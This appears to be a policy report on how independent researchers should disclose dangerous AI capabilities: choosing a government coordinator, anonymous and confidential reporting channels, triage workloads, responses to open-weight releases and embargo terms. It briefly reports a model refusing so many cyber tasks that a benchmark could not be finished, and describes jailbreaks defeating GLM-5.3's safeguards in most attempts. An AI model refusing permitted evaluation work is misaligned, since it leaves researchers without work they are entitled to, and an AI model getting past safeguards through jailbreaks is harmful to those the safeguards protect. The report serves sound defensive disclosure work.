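A dedicated channel for independent researchers would work best if it combined the hub's open submissions with the specialist working groups of the coordinated-disclosure plan. Ortega's proposed duty to report would be a useful addition for hosted models, because it would stop a company from withholding a finding that an outsider had sent it.

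### Which agency should receive the reports

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* says that the coordinator needs technical expertise, close relationships with defenders, impartiality and very good security. It compares four agencies that could host the coordinator and finds no obvious choice. None of the proposals reports that independent researchers were asked which agency they would trust, so the last column of the table below is an inference from each agency's powers.

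| Host | Expertise | Access to classified work | Regulatory power | Likely trust among finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, in the Commerce Department | AI chips and export controls; some past experience of capability reports | Not described in the proposals | Enforces export controls | Low for anyone who may have broken them |
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI, also in Commerce | Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities | Leads unclassified tests, but works with defence and intelligence agencies | None | Probably the highest of the four |
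| CISA, in Homeland Security | Sharing cyber threat information; less clear for biology and chemistry | Not described in the proposals | Can issue binding directives to federal agencies | Fairly high among security researchers |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons and AI testing | Classified test facilities in its national laboratories | Does not regulate AI, but controls nuclear-weapon secrets | Low for someone holding possible nuclear data |

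BIS is a poor choice for independent researchers, though it may suit companies. A researcher who has emailed a controlled laboratory procedure to a developer in China would have to report the finding to the agency that enforces the export rule they may have broken.

The proposals differ on whether CISA has the expertise to deal with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Croxton and colleagues see no reason to think it does, while the coordinated-disclosure plan notes that CISA's parent department is responsible for domestic protection against those threats. Both can be right, because staff elsewhere in the department may know about chemical weapons while the CISA staff who read incoming reports do not. CISA would be a good lead for cyber findings but less suited to be the first to read reports of other dangers.

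Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that people may trust a system more if the agency running it cannot punish them. In American aviation, the regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to enforce its rules. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

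A neutral host is not enough to secure participation, however. NASA also runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined it. Wei and Heim add that AI companies compete hard and may be reluctant to share information. Independent researchers have fewer commercial secrets to protect, so the low participation among railways is a stronger warning about AI companies than about these researchers.

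The drawback of a non-regulatory host is that it cannot order a developer to act. Wei and Heim found that public reports to regulators have improved product safety, especially when the regulator can respond with enforcement. The coordinator could therefore receive and assess reports itself, then pass confirmed findings to agencies with enforcement powers.

CAISI is the best candidate to receive most reports because its staff can test models and have no power to punish researchers. It would need separate funding for this work and clear rules about what it tells developers it has testing agreements with. It might be slow to accept a finding that its own tests had missed, so a second agency should be able to review rejected reports. Reports containing possible nuclear-weapon data should go straight to the Energy Department, which has the people and facilities to handle them.

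### Would the public flood it?

The coordinated-disclosure plan addresses this objection by recommending a narrow office over a general center for AI risks, which might receive an enormous number of reports. It cites the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material, as an example of the trouble excessive reporting can cause. Wei and Heim warn that reports can overwhelm a system if many of them are really product complaints.

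The plan would tell people clearly that the office wants only a small set of serious findings, and would give everyone a standard form. Companies, known testers and recognised experts would also get an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority.

That would help the office cope, but the signature would put unknown researchers at the back of the queue regardless of what they had found. Ranking reports by their level of evidence would be fairer. A hobbyist who has had a chemist grade the model's answers should go ahead of a well-known tester who has only a transcript. Staff would still have to check each claim, and the triage process would have to settle how they do so with limited time.

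### Would it duplicate what exists?

Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for American companies to report cyber incidents. These are spread across 22 agencies and some are duplicates, which Wei and Heim say makes it hard to combine the reported information and learn from it. A new AI office could add to this problem, particularly if Congress also created a hub and a fusion center with their own forms.

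No federal office openly invites independent researchers to report a capability that has harmed nobody. Wei and Heim note that only experts or red-teamers may be able to discover some AI hazards, and that they may need a different reporting system from the one for ordinary users.

The best way to limit duplication is for all recipients to share one form. A researcher would submit it once, and the coordinator would send a software flaw to CISA and a chemistry finding to the chemical-weapons group. The coordinated-disclosure plan would also leave people free to contact an agency they already know, which matters in an emergency. Building the form on FLARE-AI's data format would make sense, so that researchers would not have to retype a report already written for a private coordinator.

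### Would finders tell a security agency?

Many researchers may not want to give the government a record of the dangerous answers they have obtained. The coordinated-disclosure plan gives them some reason to hesitate, because it recommends that every working group include the Department of Justice in case a matter leads to criminal proceedings. The department might be interested only in an attacker, but a researcher who is unsure whether the test was legal cannot know that in advance.

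Fear of legal consequences discourages reporting in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Survey answers may not match behavior, but the office could easily offer legal protection for reports if Congress agreed.

Hersman proposes a firewall to stop regulators and law enforcement from using information against the companies that share it with her fusion center. Congress could extend the same protection to outsiders, with the limits suggested earlier for a law on capability reports. This would require a statute, because CAISSI cannot promise on its own that federal prosecutors will ignore what it has been told. An American statute would not bind prosecutors in other countries, so the hobbyist in Leeds would still need advice from a British lawyer.

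Researchers would also find it easier to trust the office if they started with the cautious first message, which contains very little that a prosecutor could use. The coordinator could then explain who will read the evidence and what protection applies before asking for any.

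## Anonymous and confidential reporting

A researcher who fears prosecution or losing their account may want to report a dangerous capability anonymously. The developer may still be able to work out who sent the report, and whoever reads it may have no obvious way to ask the researcher questions.

### Who can still identify the reporter

In *anonymous* reporting, the recipient does not know who the reporter is, while in *confidential* reporting, the recipient knows the reporter's name and promises to keep it secret. In *pseudonymous* reporting, the reporter uses an invented name or a separate email address, so the recipient can reply and can tell that two messages come from the same person. The hobbyist who reported Model Y from a new email address was reporting pseudonymously.

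These terms describe only what the recipient knows. Other people may have their own ways of finding out.

| Who might identify the reporter | Anonymous | Pseudonymous | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | Possibly, by matching the report to its account logs | Possibly, and each further message adds clues | Possibly, from its logs or if the recipient passes on the name |
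| Recipient | Only from clues in the report | Only from clues in the messages | Yes |
| Court | Can order a company to hand over logs | Can also order an email provider to hand over account records | Can order the recipient to reveal the name |
| Someone making a public-records request | May get the text, which has no name on it | May get the text and the invented name | May get the name, unless an exemption applies |

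Account logs are the main threat to anonymity for anyone who has tested a hosted model. If a report quotes a prompt word for word, the developer can search for it and find the account, along with the email address and often the payment card behind it. FLARE-AI has an optional field for a session identifier, which Longpre and colleagues included to help developers retrieve the right log. The developer can also use the identifier to find out whose session it was.

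An anonymous reporter should therefore leave that field empty and paraphrase any prompts. A first message about a hosted model would normally include the exact time of the test, but this can also identify the account. Giving only the week is safer, though the developer may be unsure which version of the model answered.

Researchers can stay anonymous much more easily when reporting on open-weight models than on hosted ones, because running weights locally leaves no log with the developer. There may be other traces, since some models on Hugging Face require users to share their contact details with the developer before downloading, and a company that rents out computers knows who paid. But a list of several thousand downloaders doesn't show which of them wrote a report.

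A court order may override a coordinator's promise of confidentiality. Wei and Heim say policymakers should consider whether courts can obtain AI incident reports. Public-records requests are a risk only when the report goes to a public body. US federal agencies can withhold personal details if releasing them would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy, and California exempts reports made through its portal. Researchers who never give an agency their names do not need these exemptions to keep their names from being released.

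### Which systems accept anonymous reports

Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymity: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. The team checked whether people could submit a report without disclosing their identity, not whether anyone could trace them afterwards. Researchers also told the team that forms were often unclear about anonymity.

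Anthropic's and CERT/CC's forms are for vulnerabilities, and the AI Incident Database makes reports public, so none of the three is a good fit for reporting a dangerous capability. Anthropic could also search its logs to try to identify an anonymous reporter.

FLARE-AI also accepts reports without contact details. An early version required them, but the team made them optional because requiring them was a barrier to anonymous reporting. The form still encourages people to leave an address and explains how it helps with follow-up.

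The system protects the identifiers it collects by *hashing* them, or turning each one into a code that nobody can directly reverse. But unless the system mixes in a secret value first, someone who suspects a particular person can hash that person's email address and check whether the codes match.

### How an anonymous mailbox works

An anonymous mailbox lets the recipient of a report ask follow-up questions without having the reporter's contact details, because the reporter returns to the mailbox to read them. The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool has one. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, links to the tool at an integrityline.app address, so the tool appears to run on Integrity Line, a product of the software company EQS.

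Two other European authorities that use EQS software explain their mailboxes in more detail. One is the European Central Bank, in the ECB's *Whistleblowing* guide for people reporting problems at banks. The other is Austria's audit regulator, in APAB's *Whistleblower-Service*. The process has five steps:

1. **Choose a safe device.** The ECB tells people not to use devices, networks or workplaces belonging to their employer, or to anyone else who should not know about the report.
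2. **Fill in the form.** APAB asks for the main subject and then gives the reporter about a page of free text. Both authorities accept supporting files.
3. **Open the mailbox.** On the ECB's platform, the reporter receives a report number and creates a password. APAB lets reporters choose both a username and a password.
4. **Come back for questions.** Staff leave their questions in the mailbox. They have no address to notify, so the reporter has to log in regularly to look.
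5. **Answer in the same place.** The two sides can continue for as long as they need to, and the reporter never has to give a name.

The ECB cannot restore access for someone who forgets the report number or password. It also deletes submissions from the platform, moving relevant ones to its internal system, so reporters may want to keep their own copies. Both authorities warn that a file can contain its author's name. A researcher with a spreadsheet of test results can check the file's properties before uploading it, or paste the figures into the text box instead.

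EQS, the vendor of Integrity Line, says the product does not store internet addresses, locations or details of people's devices. A reporter has no practical way to check this.

SecureDrop, which many newspapers use to receive leaks, depends less on such a promise. Sources reach it through Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers so the site never receives the visitor's IP address. SecureDrop then gives the source a passphrase of random words, which works like the report number and password. A researcher can get some of the same protection by opening an ordinary mailbox in the Tor Browser, if the site allows it.

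The technology does not determine who reads the report or how soon. The AI Office's page for its tool gives no deadlines, but eucrim reports that the office will confirm receipt within seven working days and say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. It should then give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A researcher could therefore wait almost three weeks to learn that a report has gone to the wrong place, which is a long time, particularly if a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

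Three staff members receive all reports made through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, advised on the channel's policies. It thinks the protections look promising but cannot verify how they work in practice.

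The tool is open only to people with a professional connection to a provider, and that connection is hard to check without asking who they are. In *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox*, Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's whistleblower directive requires reporting systems to protect reporters and to accept submissions only from people entitled to make them. They argue that existing tools often amount to an anonymous inbox and meet only some of the directive's requirements.

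### Taking the name, then removing it

Reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System are confidential at first and later become anonymous. A pilot who strays into restricted airspace, for example, can send NASA a report with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts can phone the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it to the pilot as proof of having reported. NASA keeps a version of the report without the name, so it no longer has a record of who sent it.

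The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, offers them limited immunity in return for reporting. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a penalty if the violation was accidental, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The scheme excludes accidents and criminal offences.

Wei and Heim attribute the system's success partly to these guarantees and partly to the FAA involving the industry early in the design. They are unsure it would work for AI, where competition discourages sharing and the labour unions that help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs barely exist.

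Those doubts concern companies and their staff, but the more serious problem for independent researchers is that nobody could offer them the same immunity. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot because it is the body that would normally do so. A researcher may have to worry about a developer, a federal prosecutor and the authorities in another country, and none of them can make promises for the others. There is also no neutral agency that now fills NASA's role.

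The conditions of the immunity would also exclude many researchers. A pilot can enter restricted airspace by mistake, but a researcher who jailbreaks a model does it on purpose. The exclusion for crimes would remove protection from the people with the most to fear, those who might have broken export law or section 58 of the UK Terrorism Act. A version for AI would have to protect deliberate testing within stated limits.

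*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes how European aviation law, under Regulation 376/2014, combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of people who report and compulsory removal of identifying details. The paper suggests a similar approach for the incident reports that the AI Act requires from providers. Extending that approach to outside researchers would require a further change in the law.

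### The case for identity checks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearinghouse to run "know-your-customer" checks on everyone who submits a report, like those that banks run on new customers. They do not argue for the checks at length, but there are good reasons for them.

Anonymous reporting carries a risk of false reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI agents are becoming better at writing convincing reports, and that attackers could abuse a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents. A company could also send in false claims about a rival's model. A coordinator that knows who its reporters are can ban people who lie and spend less time on the next report from the same source. But identity checks may cause honest hobbyists to give up on reporting, and an attacker with money can hire someone to pass them.

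Urgent follow-up is also easier when the coordinator knows who the reporter is. The coordinator can phone a known reporter the same afternoon, but an anonymous reporter may not check their mailbox for a week.

Rewards are harder to pay anonymously, because the paying organisation usually needs the reporter's legal name for tax and sanctions checks. A reporter who wants to stay anonymous may have to give up the reward.

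Getting credit for an anonymous report is a smaller problem. Security researchers often publish under invented names, and someone who wants recognition later can write a statement containing their name, a description of the finding and a long random string, then include only the statement's checksum in the first message. Publishing the full statement later proves that they wrote it before sending the report. The random string prevents others from guessing the statement's wording and testing their guess against the checksum.

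### The case for anonymity

When a clearinghouse checks researchers' identities, it creates a list of people who may have broken a rule, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing a model for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. That list would be useful to a company's lawyers and attractive to hackers. A court could also order the clearinghouse to disclose it, even if the clearinghouse wanted to protect the researchers.

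Wei and Heim find that anonymity can help when people fear reprisals and can encourage reports from third parties who were not responsible for what went wrong. Independent researchers often fit both descriptions. Most mandatory reporting systems, by contrast, require companies to identify themselves, at least in confidence.

A coordinator can also check many claims about AI models without knowing who made them. If a stranger claims that Model Y answers chemistry questions well, staff can download the model and test it. The reporter's identity matters more when the evidence is expensive to reproduce, such as a laboratory trial with volunteers, because the coordinator has to rely on the people who ran it.

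A coordinator who required every researcher to give a name would lose some reports that could easily be verified. It makes more sense to ask for a name only when the next step depends on one.

### A tiered design

A coordinator could accept anonymous warnings and reserve identity checks for the handover of sensitive evidence. This would involve three stages.

1. **Anonymous notice.** The reporter sends the cautious first message described earlier, with only a rough account of who else knows. The form has no upload button and asks people not to include prompts or answers. It opens a mailbox at the end.
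2. **Questions through the mailbox.** A specialist asks for whatever would help to confirm the finding using harmless material. The reporter can refuse any question that might identify them.
3. **Identity check.** If the coordinator needs hazardous transcripts or a working jailbreak, one member of staff confirms who the reporter is. That person keeps the name away from the report and deletes it when the case closes, leaving the reporter with a dated receipt.

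Suppose the hobbyist who tested Model Y uses this system and reports that a chemist marked eight of ten answers correct. The coordinator's own chemist writes ten new problems, and staff run them on a downloaded copy of the model. If it gets seven or eight right, the coordinator has good support for the claim without learning anything about the hobbyist. The coordinator can also compare Model Y with a search engine and older models without knowing the hobbyist's name. Many reports about open-weight models could end at the second stage.

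A jailbreak of a hosted model is more likely to reach the third. The developer may need the exact wording to block it, and the coordinator should know who the reporter is before accepting a file that could contain weapons information. Whether the reporter can lawfully send the file may depend on where the reporter and the coordinator are. Knowing the reporter's name also lets the coordinator ask where other copies are and contact the reporter if one leaks.

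Before checking a researcher's identity, the coordinator should explain who will learn their name and what protection applies. It should also say that deleting the name later will not protect the researcher if a court demands it first. A researcher who withdraws at that point has still delivered a warning, and the coordinator can ask the developer to run its own tests.

The receipt could matter a great deal to a hobbyist in Britain who is accused of keeping terrorist information. They would want to show that they had reported it promptly, which is hard to do if the report was completely anonymous. Reporters who stop at the second stage should keep a copy of the notice and their mailbox login so they can show that the report was theirs.

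### If the reporter disappears

Some reporters will lose their passwords or get nervous and stop checking the mailbox. How much this hinders the investigation depends on what the coordinator already has. If Model Y's reporter stops responding after the first notice, staff can still download the model and test it. But if someone reports a universal jailbreak of a hosted model and disappears before describing it, the coordinator knows only that a jailbreak may exist. The developer can look for it but may never find the same one.

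An anonymous report has to be useful on its own, because the reporter may never answer follow-up questions. The form could ask reporters to choose a date for their next visit, so that staff know when a missing reply suggests a problem. If the reporter doesn't return by that date, the coordinator should test what it can and pass on the warning, marked as unconfirmed. Waiting longer would leave defenders less time to act.

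### If the details reveal a name

A report can identify its author without naming anyone. Suppose 40,000 people have downloaded Model Y, and the report mentions that its author is a chemist, lives in the UK and works at a university. If one downloader in 50 is a chemist, one in 20 lives in the UK and one in ten works at a university, and these traits are independent of each other, the number of people who fit is:

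40,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 4

A colleague or a determined investigator could probably work out which of the four it was. If the report had mentioned only the chemistry, 800 people would have fit. The true numbers would differ because the traits overlap (chemists are more likely than most people to work at universities), but each extra detail still reduces the number of people who fit.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standard incident reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a sufficient number of reports. This protects people but leaves out detail that a specialist might want. Under the tiered design, the reporter can put off choosing between protection and detail by writing only "chemistry" and "Europe" in the first notice, then supplying more through the mailbox if the coordinator explains why it matters. Before passing a report on,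 staff should remove anything about the reporter that the next reader does not need.

Some findings will identify the researcher, however carefully the report is written. If only two laboratories in the world work on a procedure, a report that a model can troubleshoot it probably came from one of them. Researchers in this position would do better to report confidentially, with a lawyer's advice, than to rely on anonymity, because a reader who knows the field could work out who they are.

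## What the recipient does, and when findings are published

Whoever receives a report of a dangerous capability has to check it, warn the people who can reduce the harm, and agree with the finder on what to publish. The finder doesn't see most of this work, and it can stall at any point.

### From receipt to publication

A developer, a private coordinator and a government office should all take the same seven steps.

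1. **Acknowledge.** Within two working days, a person replies, gives the report a reference number and names whoever will read it. An automatic receipt does not count. If the researcher asks a week later and staff cannot say who has the report, probably nobody is reading it.
2. **Move to a secure channel.** The recipient offers an encrypted route before it asks for evidence, and gives access only to named readers. A request to email the transcript is a clear sign of failure. So is a question about the evidence from someone who was not on the list.
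3. **Reproduce with qualified experts.** Staff run the same version of the model and a specialist marks the answers, using harmless stand-in questions where possible. A recipient that "could not reproduce" a finding should say which version it ran, how often it tried and who marked the results. If it can't, the finding remains untested.
4. **Grade.** The recipient records how bad the harm could be separately from how good the evidence is, and gives reasons for both. With a single score, a well-proven nuisance can look the same as a poorly proven catastrophe. Grading has also failed if nearly every open case has the same grade.
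5. **Notify those who can act.** Each defender gets the part it can use. A DNA-synthesis company needs to know what kind of order its screening would miss, but has no use for the jailbreak. If a defender replies "what do you want us to do?", the warning was too vague.
6. **Report back.** The finder hears the grade, what kinds of organisation have had a warning, and the date of the next update. If that date passes in silence, the finder should treat the case as stalled and approach another recipient.
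7. **Agree on publication.** The two sides settle a date and a list of what to leave out, preferably before the finder hands over any evidence. A request to wait "until further notice" means they have no agreement.

Staff who test a reported jailbreak too few times may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. If a jailbreak works one time in 20, a single attempt will fail 95% of the time, and 20 attempts will all fail about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Staff would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

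If someone already seems to be using the capability, the recipient should warn defenders at once, before testing the finding, and mark the warning as unconfirmed.

### Sorting 1,000 reports

Suppose a hypothetical office receives 1,000 reports in a year, and 20 of them are serious. A first reader sorts them quickly, correctly classifying 90% of the serious reports and 90% of the others.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
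|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to specialists | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Rejected | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Although the reader is right 90% of the time, only 18 of the 116 reports that reach the specialists are serious, or about 16%. The other 98 are false alarms, because most reports aren't serious and the reader mistakenly forwards 10% of those.

At half an hour per report, the first screen takes 500 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. If specialists then spend two days on each report that passes, they need 232 days, slightly more than a full working year for one person, and they spend 196 of those days on reports that turn out not to matter. The reports would cover biology, chemistry and computer security, so one person could not do the work alone. An office therefore needs a few readers and a larger pool of part-time specialists. The 2024 plan for a 15-person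 office in the Commerce Department budgeted for the readers but not for the testing.

A second quick review can help or hurt, depending on which reports it covers. Suppose a second reader is also right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the first. If that reader checks the 116 reports that passed, only about 26 go on to the specialists, which saves them 180 days of work. But the second reader also rejects about two more serious reports, so the office misses nearly four of the 20.

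If the second reader checks the 884 rejected reports instead, about 90 go to the specialists, probably including both of the serious ones that the first reader missed. The office then catches nearly all 20 serious reports but needs 180 extra days of specialist time. That much time is hard to justify for two reports unless one concerns a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

A second review would take less time if it covered only rejected reports that allege mass casualties or whose finders object to the decision. If 150 of the 884 met either criterion, including both of the missed ones, the second reader would send about 17 to the specialists, which would take roughly 34 days. This is the best use of a second review, provided the office tells finders when it rejects their reports and lets them object.

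All these figures optimistically assume that the two readers make different mistakes. Both may reject a report because it is badly written or in poor English. The second reader should at least not see the first reader's notes. The office can also slip invented reports, some of them serious, into the queue and count how many of the serious ones its readers miss. Otherwise it will never know its error rate, because it rarely learns what was in the reports it rejected.

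### Acting on weights that are already public

After a serious finding about published weights passes triage, the recipient can ask four groups for help. Each can make misuse harder for some people, though none can undo the release.

**Hosting platforms** can remove a model or make people ask for access. In June 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, and then disabled downloads. But people had already made copies, which continued to circulate elsewhere. The danger of GPT-4chan was hateful text, not weapons, but removing a model with a weapons capability would have the same limits.

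Licences can make removal even less effective. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released that model under an MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it, so if one site takes the model down, another can lawfully put it up. The file is 1.51 terabytes, so it fits on one ordinary hard drive, and a home connection of 100 megabits per second could download it in about a day and a half. Removal works best in the first hours after a release, because copies spread quickly, as Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes. The platform would also have to trace modified versions of the model.

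**Companies that serve the model** can filter what users ask and what the model answers. In summer 2026 the French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web. A hosting company could put such a filter in front of another developer's model. Filters are more useful for very large models, because few people own the hardware to run a 1.51-terabyte model and many will pay a company to run it. But anyone who rents machines and loads the weights themselves can leave the filter out, and a customer blocked by one company can move to another that hasn't heard of the finding.

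**The developer** can change its next release, as Moonshot said it had done by removing cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making this routine through tiered release, in which developers open up a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment supports. But the older version stays in circulation and can lower the standard that later versions are held to.

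The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how that could happen. The model's developer rates the cyber risk of an open-weight model as "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The top rating, "Critical", applies only if the model contributes decisively to a severe attack, or to a broad shift in favour of attackers, that would have been impossible with an already released open model or a frontier model without robust safeguards. This comparison is reasonable for a single release. But after one developer has published a dangerous model, later models of similar ability add little risk by this measure and can be rated "Limited". A recipient who confirms a dangerous capability in published weights should therefore ask other developers not to treat that model as an acceptable baseline.

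**Defenders outside AI** can strengthen the barriers between a model's answer and an attack. This is the only one of the four responses that works against someone with a private copy of the model. The best-documented case in biology is the protein-design work described at the start, in which Microsoft's researchers helped patch the software that screens DNA orders before they published. The patched tools caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that the team thought most likely to work, but the rest could still get through. Screening also cannot stop an order to a company that doesn't screen, and it does nothing about chemical weapons.

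Anthropic tried to give cybersecurity defenders a head start by limiting who could use Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced it, Fasano and colleagues judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had similarly strong abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its caution was worthwhile. Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and users install the update, so the number of completed fixes would measure what the five months achieved better than the number of vulnerabilities found.

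### Publishing early, late or never

People who favour early publication argue that secrecy protects a finding about open weights only briefly, because anyone can run the same test. Publication also reaches defenders the finder would never have thought of, and helps companies learn what they are building into their products. Developers often do not provide this information themselves. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have run private tests, but customers cannot use unpublished results. The review gave no comparable figure for American developers.

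The argument for delaying publication is that defenders are slower than attackers. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. An early announcement may alert attackers to a useful model before the hospital has found the money and staff to respond. Delay helps much less when defenders can do nothing in the meantime, or when nobody has told them about the problem.

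Some details should never become public. Defenders can learn that a model troubleshoots a dangerous procedure without seeing the procedure, which will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. But keeping the details secret permanently means outsiders have to take the finding on trust. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* makes this point about misuse tests in general, saying that keeping them opaque may reduce the risk of spreading hazardous information but also makes their quality harder to verify and their results harder to compare.

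The protein-design study is an example of a good compromise. The paper is public, but a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code and decides which researchers may have them. This lets other specialists check the work without making the sensitive material public. A coordinator could do the same for capability reports, deciding separately who may see each part of a finding.

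| Part of the finding | When to publish |
|---|---|
| The model, the general field and the strength of the evidence | Early, once the main defenders have had a warning |
| Harmless stand-in questions, the marking scheme and the scores | With the summary or soon after, unless the questions would help someone train a more dangerous model |
| The kind of defence that the capability defeats | After the defence has improved |
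| Jailbreak wording, hazardous answers and modified weights | Never in public; only to approved reviewers, and only if they need them |

This favours early publication for most findings about open weights. The strongest objection is that naming the model in the first row directs attackers to it. That is a serious problem for a model that only specialists have noticed, and the coordinator could leave out its name for a while. The objection is weaker for a famous model, which attackers are probably testing already.

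### What SaferAI published about GLM-5.2

SaferAI's summer 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2 is an example of public reporting on a well-known model. The Next Web reports that SaferAI put the model's cyber and biology abilities a few months behind those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which are both hosted models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

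The refusals also make the cyber comparison less certain, because they left Opus 4.7 without a full benchmark score. But two government institutes reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US testing centre, judged its cyber capabilities to be level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also found it level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

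The evaluators differ more on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models, which implies that they blocked some, but SaferAI saw no refusals. The two may have asked different questions. The difference matters little for anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware, because they can remove the safeguards.

The Next Web's account of the SaferAI findings contains no prompts, task descriptions or answers from the model. SaferAI had no jailbreak to withhold, because the model refused nothing and so no jailbreak was needed. Attackers could learn from the findings that a free, powerful model would not refuse their requests, but they could also have learned this by using the model for an afternoon. Others had already published on its abilities. Nine days after the release of the weights, Axios' *China's new open-source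 model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had separately found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at cybersecurity investigation and finding vulnerabilities. SaferAI's publication therefore probably helped attackers very little, and it gave the public a direct comparison of refusals.

Showing that publication improved anything is much harder. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer questions from TechCrunch, the news site that reported the findings. The company was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. It had released GLM-5.2's weights three days after giving subscribers access. *GLM-5.3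 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the tests and that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks.

Z.ai attributed the delay to GLM-5.3's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. It is unclear whether SaferAI or the two institutes also influenced the decision. If Anthropic's tests are right, the two weeks did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. So within about two months of the weights' release, Z.ai had changed its release procedure but still published a more capable model with weak protections.

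### Ending an embargo without a patch

Because nobody can patch published weights, the finder and the recipient need to choose another way to end the embargo.

**A countermeasure is in place.** This condition is the closest equivalent to a software patch. It worked for DNA screening because the team could identify the companies involved and measure whether their tools had improved. The two sides have to define "in place" in advance, for example as "the five largest suppliers have installed the update". Otherwise the slowest defender determines when the findings are published. This condition can't be used for a capability that has no countermeasure.

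**Someone else finds it.** Once someone else has independently found the capability, secrecy protects little. Rediscovery would have ended an embargo on the GLM-5.2 findings within nine days. But attackers don't announce what they rediscover, so an embargo that ends this way will often end too late. Rediscovery should also lift the embargo only on what the other finder has made public. For example, the results Graphistry and Semgrep published didn't justify releasing hazardous transcripts from a different test.

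One trigger for publication is a fixed deadline. In software security, CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team gives companies 90. A deadline is simple and prevents the recipient from stalling, but it may arrive before defenders are ready. At that point, only a summary without technical details should be published.

Cyber findings in hosted models should probably be published within four months, because open models take at least that long to catch up. After that, defenders who have heard nothing may face the capability in an open model that no company can switch off. If the model's weights are already public, there is no such lag, and the findings should be published much sooner.

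A combination works better than any one of these endings. The terms might read:

> We will publish a summary 45 days after our first message to you. It will name the model and field and state how strong the evidence is, but will contain no prompts, answers or methods. The coordinator may grant extensions of 45 days, up to a year in total, if someone is building a countermeasure and can show progress. We will publish sooner if another party publishes the same finding or we learn of misuse. Only reviewers approved by the coordinator will see the details, and this restriction has no end date.

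Because the deadline runs from the first message, a developer cannot delay publication by failing to reply. Under these terms, Mindgard would have published its Kimi findings two days earlier than it did. The protein-design team would have needed several extensions, but could have justified them by showing how many more sequences each version of the screening caught. A chemistry finding with no expected countermeasure would get no extension, so the summary would come out after 45 days and the hazardous answers would stay with the reviewers.

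If the finder and the developer still disagree about whether a sentence in the summary reveals too much, the coordinator should decide, after asking a specialist whether the sentence would save an attacker any work. If they have no coordinator, the finder can ask a specialist who works for neither side and leave the sentence out until that person answers.
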